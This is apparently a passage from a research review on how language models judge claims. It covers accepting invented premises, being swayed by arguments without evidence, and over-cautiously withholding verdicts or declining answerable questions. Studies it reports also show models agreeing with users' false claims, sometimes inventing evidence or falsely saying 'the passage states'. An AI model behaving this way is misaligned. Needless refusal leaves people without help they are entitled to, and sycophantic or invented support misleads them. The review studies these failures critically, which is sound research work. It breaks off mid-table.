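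This is a debatable example of a false acceptance, because looking up a section number is a smaller step than knowing that troponin is a sign of heart damage, which SciFact's judges are expected to know. The example still shows how a model can accept a claim without finding it in the text. Accepting claims this way would do more harm with an invented precedent, which may be a real case on the right subject that the court never cited.

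### Having enough to go on

A model may notice that a fact is missing but stop looking for it once someone supplies a substitute. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows this with school mathematics problems. In one, Jones has 14 items and the problem gives no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

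Madiraju calls the premise about Ohio *inert* and the premise about the price *actionable*. Neither appears in the original problem, so both are equally unsupported, and they differ only in whether the model can calculate with them. Across four models with between 2 and 26 billion parameters, the share of replies calling the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower with an actionable premise than with an inert one. In the largest model, it fell from 91 to 79 per cent when the premise concerned someone named in the problem.

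But $42 is a good answer to the question of what Jones would earn at $3 each. People often ask others to assume something for a calculation, and the prompt didn't tell the models to use only the original problem. Madiraju accepts this objection and explains that "validity" in the title means support by the source, since the premises were unsupported rather than false. The main experiment therefore shows what leads a model to check, but not that the model failed a check it was asked to make. The behaviour it tests also overlaps with the tendency to go along with what a user presupposes.

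Two other results are harder to excuse. In tests based on Wikipedia passages, models sometimes introduced the invented premise with "The passage states", which is false on any reading of the question. Madiraju also altered partly worked solutions given to the smallest model. The model still reached the right answer 98 per cent of the time when a number late in the working was deleted, but only 35 per cent of the time when that number was replaced with a wrong one. The original problem contained the information needed to catch the mistake, but the model flagged only about a third of the wrong numbers.

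The pattern did not carry over to grading. Madiraju gave the same four models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. The largest model objected to 29 per cent of the solutions with an invented fact but only 5 per cent of those with a missing step, the reverse of what Madiraju had predicted. Passing a solution with a missing step is often reasonable because a reader can fill in the step. It is harder to defend passing one with an invented fact, yet the largest model passed 71 per cent of these and the smaller models passed even more.

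### Treating signs of quality as proof

A model judging whether an experiment is sound can be misled by features that usually accompany good work. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,858 pairs of research proposals. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a highly rated machine-learning paper. The other was a copy in which a language model had introduced one methodological flaw, typically by changing about 2 per cent of its roughly 1,050 words. Models had to pick the sounder design and were shown each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 picked the original both times in 77.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

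The researchers read the models' reasoning from cases where the flawed version was preferred. Often a model had answered an easier question than whether the experiment could support its conclusion. In what the researchers call "convention as validity", the model treats common practice as evidence that a method is right. One model favoured a flawed design partly because it "explicitly aligns with common practice in visual RL", a branch of machine learning that trains systems to act on images, but common use does not make a method suitable for this experiment.

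In "specificity as rigor", the model treats detail or openness as a sign of sound work. One proposal used captions that gave away information the method should not have had. The model identified this "minor supervision leak" but preferred the design because the proposal disclosed the leak. Researchers should disclose such leaks, but a disclosed leak still undermines the result. Models also repeated the flawed proposal's justification as if it were independent evidence.

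Other errors came from recalling the original paper incorrectly or using a sound principle where it didn't apply. Some models criticised both designs without working out which criticism mattered most. Others called the same choice a flaw or a strength depending on the order of the designs.

These descriptions rely on reasoning traces, so comparing the model's choices when the two designs swap places gives more reliable evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 per cent of individual presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs. Ebadian and colleagues found that, in 92 per cent of the pairs it got right in only one order, its explanation had correctly identified the planted flaw, yet it still chose the flawed design when the order was swapped. On a harder subset, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better when told that one of the two designs was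 flawed.

Some of the models' supposed errors may be reasonable judgements. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined a sample of the pairs, and the researchers estimate from this sample that 86 per cent of the whole set contain a real and consequential flaw. The reviewers confirmed such a flaw in only 52 of the 79 reviewed pairs (66 per cent) that all three of the strongest models in the early tests got wrong. For most of the pairs they did not confirm, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but were not convinced that it had made the experiment worse.

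### Being moved by an argument without evidence

A model can also change its judgement of a claim because it has read an argument for it, even if the argument contains no new facts. *Arguments that Alter Minds* used 100 everyday questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People and 17 models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

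One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is "bedroom". The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it is that many people share one. Both are true of some bedrooms, but neither gives any information about this person's. The researchers say that such arguments only describe circumstances that would matter if they were true.

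The table shows how far the average rating moved on the general-knowledge questions, one of the two sets in the study.

| Raters | Wrong answer, argument for | Wrong answer, argument against | Right answer, argument for | Right answer, argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.44 | −1.08 |
| OpenAI models | +1.03 | −0.76 | +0.25 | −1.74 |
| Other models | +0.92 | −0.47 | +0.31 | −1.21 |

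An argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings of that answer about twice as much as it raised people's. The OpenAI models' average rating of wrong answers rose from 2.24, near "technically possible", to 3.27, a little above "plausible". People, however, rated right answers lower after seeing an argument for them. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it sound less certain.

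GPT-4o could produce an argument for any answer on request, so the existence of an argument is no reason to believe the answer. Some of the movement in the ratings may still be defensible, because an argument can remind a reader of a possibility they had overlooked, and a wrong answer in this study is only the less plausible one, so a rating of 3 is not always a mistake. Even after reading both sides, the OpenAI models rated wrong answers 0.25 higher than at the start and right answers 0.54 lower, which reduced the gap between right and wrong from 2.06 points to 1.27.

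The models in this study are old by current standards, and GPT-4o wrote the arguments, which may have made them more convincing to other OpenAI models. The last column of the table shows that argument can also produce the opposite failure, since the largest shifts were in ratings of right answers after an argument against them.

### Plausibility and validity inside the network

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It does not matter whether the premises or conclusion are actually true. For example, "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" together imply that some dogs are cats, which is false. "Some dogs are canines" is true, but it does not follow from "No dogs are cats" and "No canines are cats". A judge who considers only whether the conclusion is true will get both arguments wrong.

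Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on arguments like these. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it accepted 32.5 per cent of the invalid arguments with true conclusions but only 2 per cent of those with false ones. It also rejected 39 per cent of the valid arguments with false conclusions. Bertolazzi et al. call this bias the *content effect* and measure it as the average of two differences in accuracy. For valid arguments, the difference is the model's accuracy when the conclusion is true minus its accuracy when the conclusion is false. For invalid arguments, the subtraction is reversed. The average for this model was 0.348, where 0 means that plausibility has no influence and 1 means that it decides every answer.

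They then looked for the cause in the models' hidden states. They took the average hidden state when a model was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average when it was about to answer "invalid", which gave a validity direction that separates the two answers. They did the same for "true" and "false" when the model was judging the conclusions as separate statements. In the two models they report in most detail, the two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means that directions are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. For comparison, the directions for two other distinctions unrelated to validity, one of them between harmful and harmless requests, had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

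To test whether the similarity between the directions was a coincidence, the researchers altered a model's hidden state while it was judging validity. They added or subtracted the true–false direction to push against the answer the model was going to give. Doing this in some of the later layers reversed a large share of the verdicts. Pushing along the validity direction likewise changed judgements of whether a statement was true. A different adjustment, meant to separate validity from truth, reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

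The experiment shows that changing how a model represents truth can change its verdict on validity, but it does not show that the overlap causes the whole bias in normal use. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning first, the content effect dropped to 0.096, but across the ten models the two directions were about as similar as before. Something else must determine how much the overlap matters. The shared direction might also represent endorsement in general, since calling something "valid" or "true" endorses it, while calling it "harmless" does not.

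Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the concepts overlap because of the training data, since most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. Such texts would contain few valid arguments with false premises, so training on them would do little to teach a model the difference.

### When a shortcut is good evidence

If that suspicion is correct, the model has learned something true about the arguments it is usually given. The same defence applies to other shortcuts. Demir and Canbaz note that lawyers overwhelmingly cite cases in support of what they say. In a real brief, a claim that fits the case and isn't contradicted by the decision is therefore probably supported. In their test, however, only a quarter of the claims were supported. Similarly, methods usually become conventional because they work, and a detailed proposal is often better thought out than a vague one.

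General rules are even easier to defend, since nobody could reason without them. Someone who knows that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies. Logicians call this *default reasoning*. Its conclusions are reasonable given the information available, but they can be withdrawn later. Anyone who refused to draw them would be over-cautious about nearly everything. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the best models were right about 96 per cent of the time on uncontroversial inferences of this kind.

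The conclusion that Tweety flies must be dropped once we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Accepting a claim because it is familiar or fits a rule becomes over-generalised reasoning when a detail that decides the case was available and had no effect on the verdict. A judge who mentions that Tweety is a penguin and still concludes that Tweety flies has reasoned badly, as did the model that identified the leak in the captions and still recommended the experiment. If the judge never learned that Tweety was a penguin, the conclusion is wrong but the reasoning is not at fault.

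One can test whether a detail affected the verdict by changing it and seeing whether the verdict changes. When the premises explicitly made the individual an exception, as in "Tweety does not fly", the 28 models in the study of generics answered correctly 87 per cent of the time on average. Allaway and colleagues found models less consistent at using new information to revise what they had inferred from a generic. The size of the change also matters, because a model that handles a flat denial correctly may still miss a flaw that takes up 2 per cent of a research proposal.

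## Why does a model withhold a verdict it could give?

A model may answer "unknown" because it lacks the evidence or cannot work out what the evidence implies, and "unknown" is then often the right answer. The model is over-cautious only when it could reach a verdict from the evidence it has but still answers "unknown". Since the answer is the same in both cases, researchers have to find out what verdict the model would have given if forced to choose.

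### Demanding that the evidence spell out every part

A strict checker tests each part of a claim and accepts the claim only if every part passes. There are five parts in the claim that 28 Japanese adults drank two extra bottles of water a day for twelve weeks and that their systolic blood pressure fell: the number of people, the dose, the duration, the measurement and the direction of the change.

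Suppose the document supports all five parts, but the checker wrongly fails each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It then accepts the claim with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so it rejects 41 per cent of fully supported five-part claims. With ten parts, it would reject 65 per cent. To accept 90 per cent of supported five-part claims, it could wrongly fail only about 2 per cent of supported parts. It rejects fewer supported claims if its errors fall on the same claims, for example because one unfamiliar term appears in every part.

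Relaxing the rule has a price. Suppose the checker also wrongly passes an unsupported part with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Accepts a claim with five supported parts | Accepts a claim with one unsupported part |
|---|---|---|
| All five parts must pass | 59% | 7% |
| Any four parts are enough | 92% | 69% |

A model is right to require support for every part of a claim when the claim asserts every part and the person asking relies on all of them. The claim about a single glass of water fails on the dose alone, even if the rest matches the trial. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls this standard the closed-world assumption, under which a judge accepts a claim if and only if the evidence positively supports every condition in it. The paper shows that existing tests cannot distinguish a model that applies this standard from one that takes a shortcut called salient-constraint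 checking, so the more careful model scores no higher.

Over-caution begins when a model requires the evidence to restate each part of a claim as well as support it. *Peerify* (2026), a test of how well models verify claims made in peer review, distinguishes this from a lack of evidence. In the part of the test where the correct label never depends on a judge's opinion, the model made about 150 errors. In 83 of them, it had found the right passage but did not label the claim supported because the passage did not repeat a detail such as an exact count or a pointer to an appendix. In another 54, the search had failed to find the passage, and the model correctly reported that the text it was given did not contain the claim. A table of results would count both groups as claims wrongly labelled unsupported, although the model had the evidence it needed only in the first.

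ClaimTrace's objection that a document never gave the number of genomes in the 1,000 Genomes Project belongs with the 83. Rao and Callison-Burch define over-cautiousness as demanding explicit support for every part of a claim. The problem is the demand that support be explicit, since a careful reader also wants support for every part but will infer some of it.

### When "unknown" is on the list

Offering a model the answer "unknown" makes it withhold a verdict more often, as intended. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that some of this extra withholding is not caused by doubt.

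The current version of their study tested three small commercial models on 1,000 logic problems. Half came from FLD, a computer-generated set with proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Each problem gives facts that either prove or disprove a conclusion. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered "true" or "false". In a second version of the task, they could also answer "unknown" (or "uncertain" for FOLIO).

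| Model and problem set | Accuracy, two answers | Accuracy, "unknown" added | Answered "unknown" | Share known, if all errors were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 24% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 68% |
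| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 76% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models withheld 34.5 per cent of their verdicts. Ling and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models were withholding answers they knew. But some of the correct answers in the two-answer version must have been lucky, since a guess between true and false is right half the time. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the accuracy minus 1. The last column of the table gives *k* for the two-answer version, and in every row it is within four percentage points of the accuracy when "unknown" was an option. The totals are therefore close to what they would be if the models had only stopped guessing.

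This does not settle the matter, because some of the errors were surely faulty proofs rather than guesses, so the models could work out more answers than the last column suggests. But it does change how to read the most extreme row, GPT-5.4-nano on FLD. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, because the model withheld more answers than it had previously got right. By the same formula, it could work out about 24 per cent of the answers, and it gave 23 per cent correctly when it was allowed to withhold.

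A more direct test was to require an answer to the problems on which the models had withheld a verdict. They chose correctly 66.1 per cent of the time, which the formula converts to a known share of 32 per cent. The share ranged from about 67 per cent for the best combination of model and problem set to 5 per cent for the worst, which was again GPT-5.4-nano on FLD.

Ling and colleagues treat 32 per cent as a lower bound on the share of withheld answers that the models knew. But the follow-up also included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This gave the models a second attempt and ruled out "unknown" as the right answer, so they may have found some of the correct answers only on the second try.

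One printed example still looks like unwillingness. The task in this FLD problem, written in deliberately meaningless vocabulary, is to decide whether Kendra is presidential. With two answers available, GPT-5.4-nano chained five facts and proved that she is. With "unknown" available, it found that no fact stated one of the intermediate steps, did not try to derive that step, and answered "unknown". The model could find the proof but stopped searching early. This differs from the repeated re-checking sometimes seen in reasoning models.

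The other printed example is less convincing. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". If this means he cannot be both, Jack is not a phone and so cannot be an iPhone, which makes the statement that he is "a thing and an iPhone" false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered "uncertain". Ling and colleagues say that this reasoning matches the label "false" and that the model withheld the verdict only at the end. But the model had argued only that the statement does not follow from the premises, which does not refute it. It missed an inference, and its answer agreed with its reasoning.

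The reasoning traces as a whole provide little more evidence. The researchers used a separate program to extract the conclusion of each trace that ended in "unknown". The conclusion matched the correct label in 40.6 per cent of cases and the opposite label in 37.4 per cent, which is statistically no different from an even split. The researchers also asked the models whether they had withheld a verdict because the facts were insufficient or because the problem was difficult. The models chose insufficient facts in at least 94.6 per cent of replies. Despite the limited choice of reasons, the replies suggest that many of these verdicts were sincere mistakes about what the facts imply rather than answers held back.

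Replacing the three answers with the letters A, B and C changed the rate of withholding by at most 6.3 points, and moving "unknown" to a different place in the list changed it by at most 4.1. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked about as well as "unknown". So did "Triangular" and "Cerulean", words unrelated to logic, which changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

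Ling and colleagues conclude from this that the presence of an extra option triggers the withholding, whatever the option is called. But the instruction above the options still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". A model that decided on "undetermined" would have picked the random word because the other two options were "true" and "false". The random words therefore show that models can work out what an odd label stands for. To show that a meaningless option causes withholding by itself, the researchers would have had to remove "undetermined" from the instruction as well.

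The same problem affects their comparison with multiple-choice exams. Adding "unknown" as a fifth option to 2,000 questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Difficulty does not explain the contrast, since GPT-5.4-nano answered only half of the questions in one set correctly and still withheld an answer just 5.6 per cent of the time. But the exam instruction did not mention undetermined answers. Choosing "unknown" in a logic problem is also a claim that the facts leave the conclusion open, whereas in an exam it only admits to not knowing the answer.

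On 600 further problems where "unknown" was correct, the models gave that answer 85.1 per cent of the time, so they were far from choosing it indiscriminately. They also withheld a verdict more often on longer proofs, as they would if they were uncertain, although the rate sometimes exceeded 20 per cent even on proofs of one to three steps.

Ling and colleagues attribute 32 to 41 per cent of the withheld answers to the prompt and accept that the rest may reflect real uncertainty. Both figures are rough, since the upper one comes from the traces and the lower one from the second attempt. The models ran on a partner company's computers, and the researchers warn that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

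### Declining by default

A model can also decline to give a verdict because nothing in the question has switched off its tendency to decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. To trace how features affect one another, they built an approximate copy of the model from more interpretable components. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see whether its replies changed as the copy predicted.

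Lindsey and colleagues use the name "can't answer" for a group of features that become active when the model says it lacks the information to reply. In the copy, general features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant activate them directly, so the default is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect. A familiar name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features. The model answers if the suppression is strong enough.

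| Question | Usual reply | Change to the "known" features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? (an unknown name) | Apologises and declines | Strengthened | Names a sport, apparently at random |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppressed | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Apologises and declines | Strengthened | Makes something up |
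| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a well-known paper he did not write | Suppressed | Declines |

The Karpathy question shows the effect of suppressing the "can't answer" features too much. Karpathy is a well-known deep learning researcher, and his name weakly activated the "known" features even though the model could not name one of his papers. This was enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model gave a famous paper from his field as if it were his.

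When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known" features, the model sometimes replied to the Michael Jordan question as though it could not be answered. It normally gives the answer, so the suppression made it withhold a fact it had learned. The same thing could happen without intervention when a model has learned a fact about a person or compound whose name it barely recognises, but the researchers do not report a natural case. The reply about Josh Batson, one of their own team, may have been correct because the model may have had no information about his papers.

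These findings come from one model that is now old. The study asked it for facts about named people and never asked it to judge a claim. The researchers had to make very large changes to the features compared with their normal activity, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. They infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. The findings do corroborate earlier work by others, which had found features for known and unknown entities and shown that these influence whether a model treats a question as answerable.

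Newer models do not seem to decline by default, since they usually do not decline even questions about things absent from their training. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about items and features added to the video game Minecraft too recently for the study's documents to cover, and checked whether these might have appeared in the models' training. They tested 27 models, some in two settings. With no documents to consult, the models responded that they lacked the answer only 17.1 per cent of the time on average.

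Qwen3 32B was given older pages from the Minecraft wiki and asked how many points of protection copper horse armour gives. The correct answer is 4. Because the name was unfamiliar, the model denied that the armour exists, replying that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points.

This may still be consistent with the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The questions are set in short scenarios about horses, skeletons and other things the models know well, and these may suppress the default as Karpathy's name did. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested admitted ignorance more often. But those models were also searching a set of documents, and removing the scenarios changed what the search returned. The result fits the account but doesn't test the mechanism inside the network.

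Ling and colleagues examined the layers of a newer model, Olmo-3-7B. Adding "unknown" to the list of answers made the model favour that word much more strongly, and almost all of the increase occurred in the last eight of its 33 layers. The effect was largest in the version trained to follow instructions, about half as large in the version without that training, and slight in a version trained only by reinforcement learning. This suggests that instruction training strengthens a tendency already present. However, any model that responds to its instructions should favour a word more once the prompt lists it as an answer, so the increase alone does not show that the model was overriding an answer it had reached.

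### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers often train models to decline questions they cannot answer, so that they don't make things up. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) recognised that this training could also make models decline questions they can answer, and proposed two separate scores that compare a model's answers before and after the training.

The *over-conservativeness score* is the rate at which the trained model declines questions that the original model answered correctly. The *prudence score* is the rate at which it declines questions that the original model got wrong or declined, excluding any that the trained model now gets right. The overall *honesty score* is the average of prudence and 1 minus over-conservativeness. A model that never declines scores 0 on the first two measures and 50 per cent for honesty.

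To teach Llama 2 when to decline, the researchers first tested which questions it could answer by asking it each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. The simplest method counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right, and trained the model to apologise and decline all other questions. A second method added a statement of the model's confidence, in words, to the training examples for known questions. A third, called Multisample, used all ten answers as training examples but replaced each wrong one with an apology. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter version, on trivia questions like those used in training and on a second, unfamiliar set.

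| Method | Prudence, trivia | Over-conservativeness, trivia | Prudence, second set | Over-conservativeness, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to decline, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Simplest training | 47.7% | 9.9% | 31.0% | 9.8% |
| Training with stated confidence | 58.9% | 10.7% | 51.1% | 13.6% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 64.7% | 24.4% |

On the trivia questions, the simplest training made the model more prudent and less over-cautious than just giving it permission to decline, so more prudence does not always mean more over-caution. On the second set, every gain in prudence brought more needless declining. Multisample had the highest honesty score on both sets, but on the second it declined almost a quarter of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. This is probably because a question that the model gets right nine times in ten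 still produces one training example of declining it.

Some of the refusals in that 24.4 per cent may have been justified. A question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly once, which can happen by luck. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with 1,000 questions that the model was very likely to know, partly because it had generated them itself. Multisample declined 9.4 per cent of these, and this figure is better evidence of unwillingness to answer than the 24.4 per cent.

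More recent models trained to decline show the same pattern, sometimes much more strongly. DeclineCraft contains both unanswerable questions and 700 questions that the supplied wiki pages answer. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to decline when its documents do not contain the answer, declined to answer 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 per cent for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones.

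Part of the explanation is that Trust-Align's training taught it to answer from documents alone, while DeclineCraft also credits answers from memory. This difference cannot account for most of the 395 questions Trust-Align declined, because the search had returned the relevant passage for 91 per cent of the answerable questions, and so for at least 330 of the 395.

Thakur and colleagues find that models trained in this way decline answerable questions that other models get right. However, a model with only 3 billion parameters may have declined some of them because it did not know the answers.

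Developers' reports on training models to decline questions tend to emphasise the benefit. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. On some tests, including tests not used in its training, it did this better than much larger models. Thakur and colleagues tested the same model and found that its training had again made it decline unanswerable questions more often, but also attempt answerable ones less often. They conclude that this kind of training moves a model along the existing trade-off without improving the trade-off.

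Ordinary instruction training may have a similar side effect. Ling and colleagues compared Gemma 4 models before and after such training. On FLD, the two smallest models gained accuracy, but for each point gained, the share of solvable problems they declined to answer also rose by roughly one point. The difference had largely disappeared in the two biggest models. The researchers suspect that the training examples cause this. A model may decline because a question has no answer or because it found the question hard, and the text it writes looks the same in both cases, so a trainer who rewards the first also rewards the second.

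Training can also make models too willing to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models worse at declining to answer. One might expect this when a reward for right answers makes guessing worthwhile.

### Rejecting news that contradicts what the model believes

A model may reject a claim even when it has been given the evidence, because the claim contradicts what it has learned. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, found this while studying how a model might safely keep learning from what its users tell it. In their set-up, one model judges each incoming claim, and another learns the claims the judge accepts.

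Some claims were about invented people, so no model could have prior information about them. Others altered facts that the learning model had already learned. The researchers designated some of these alterations as lies and others as legitimate updates, which counted as true in the experiment. About half of the true claims came with a supporting sentence from a trusted source. No source supported a lie, but a lie about an invented person could come with a source that contradicted it. In the prompt, the researchers described the judge as a "strict fact-checker", asked for "true" or "false", and stated that a trusted source, if given, was correct.

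| Claim | Accepted by phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Accepted by Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact, with source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| True update, with source | 30% | 40% |
| True update, no source | 4% | 1% |

The zeros in the table for new facts without a source show ignorance, because nobody can tell from the bare claim where an invented person was born. The right verdict was "unknown", but the prompt did not allow it, and "false" was the nearest available answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested separately without any updates, did the same. It rejected about 198 of some 390 true claims, almost exactly the ones without a source, and approved only about 2 of 170 lies.

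The responses to true claims with a source show unwillingness to give a verdict. phi4 accepted 99 per cent of these claims when they concerned invented people but only 30 per cent when they contradicted something it probably believed. Both kinds came with the same assurance that the source was correct, so neither a lack of evidence nor the strict wording of the prompt can explain the difference. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.2, partly because it also rejected a third of the sourced true claims about invented people.

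The judges' rejections are partly defensible, because the researchers made these updates by replacing the correct values in real facts with wrong ones. A judge that rejected an update was right about the actual world and wrong only by the rules it had been given. Judges might more readily accept a genuine news report about a new office-holder. But a judge that will not follow a trusted source when told to is of little use for keeping another model up to date.

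It is reasonable for a model to resist a claim that contradicts what it knows when the claim has no source. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how strongly each claim contradicted what the learning model had believed at the start. At the same threshold, this measure flagged 77 per cent of the lies about known facts and 75 per cent of the updates, so a model can hardly tell the two apart from memory. In each run, about 85 lies and 50 updates contradicted known facts without a source, and a judge that rejected all of them would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The other 50 or so updates came with a source, and rejecting any of those was always a mistake.

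## Does more reasoning or more evidence help?

Longer reasoning usually makes models more accurate, but its effect on the kinds of errors they make seems to vary between studies. In some tests it makes models more likely to reject claims, and in others it makes them answer when they should withhold an answer. Longer reasoning might help a model find an exception to a rule it applies too broadly, or find the missing step when it would otherwise answer "unknown" too soon. More evidence might help with both problems.

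### Claims the user takes for granted

People often ask about a claim as though it were already settled. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of presupposition. One of the false claims is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. At the neutral level, the user asks the model to verify this. At the next, the user mentions having heard it and asks to know more, and at the strongest, the user tells the model to compile a report confirming it.

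Six models answered both with reasoning on and with little or no reasoning. A language model labelled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample. The table shows averages over the five levels, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Agreed with true claims | Disagreed with false claims | Neutral on mixed claims |
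|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% → 75.1% | 45.1% → 58.1% | 25.7% → 7.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8% → 69.8% | 54.7% → 67.2% | 6.7% → 8.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0% → 77.3% | 59.7% → 66.3% | 5.1% → 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% → 74.1% | 63.3% → 68.3% | 22.1% → 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% → 82.8% | 71.6% → 73.2% | 18.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% → 86.2% | 68.6% → 73.7% | 4.4% → 3.9% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. All six models challenged more false claims, but four also endorsed fewer true ones, although the drop was tiny for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a higher threshold for endorsing claims, most visibly in Qwen 3 8B. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims, but they also had the largest drops in neutral answers on mixed claims. Neutral answers count as correct only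 on mixed claims, so a model that stops giving them scores higher on true and false claims and lower on mixed ones.

The user's wording had a large effect even with reasoning on. As the query went from neutral to most insistent, Qwen 3 8B's agreement with true claims rose from 57.5 to 81.5 per cent, while its disagreement with false ones fell from 80.0 to 55.2 per cent. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its overall accuracy only fell from 68.2 to 67.3 per cent. The insistent wording lowered the model's threshold for agreeing with a claim, although it added no information about whether the claim was true.

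At the strongest level, where the user asks for a report confirming the claim, the reasoning models left between 37 and 70 per cent of false claims unchallenged. Some of this is obedience rather than misjudgement, since a model may write the report without assessing the claim. Obedience explains less at the mildest level, where the user only mentions having heard the claim, but this still reduced Qwen 3 8B's disagreement with false claims from 80.0 to 71.4 per cent.

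Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 reasoning traces that ended in support for a false claim. In 57 per cent, the model had expressed doubt. In 43 per cent, it selected favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them, and in about 12 per cent it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a report or article. They did not analyse a matching sample of correct answers, so these figures do not show how often doubt in a trace leads to the right verdict.

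Other studies have found that reasoning only partly reduces *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models that reasoned gave fewer sycophantic final answers, but they often defended the remaining ones with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, under pressure, reasoning models shifted towards the user's view as much as comparable models without reasoning did. Mathematical problems with contradictory premises are a harder test because they have no solution. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT 5.2, at a high reasoning setting, accepted the contradictory premises in 36 per cent of such problems. The figure was 70 per cent after the researchers excluded problems beyond the model's ability.

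### Suspecting lies and finding fakes

A model can also be credulous when no user has expressed an opinion. Psychologists use the term *truth bias* for the tendency to believe that others are honest, whether or not they are. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) measured it by asking eight models whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews were lying. Half of the reviews were deceptive, so an unbiased judge would call about 50 per cent truthful. Each model judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The table gives averages over the prompts for the three main pairs of models.

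| Developer | Model | Judged truthful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 57.2% |
| OpenAI | o3 (reasoning) | 54.5% | 69.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.8% | 58.8% |
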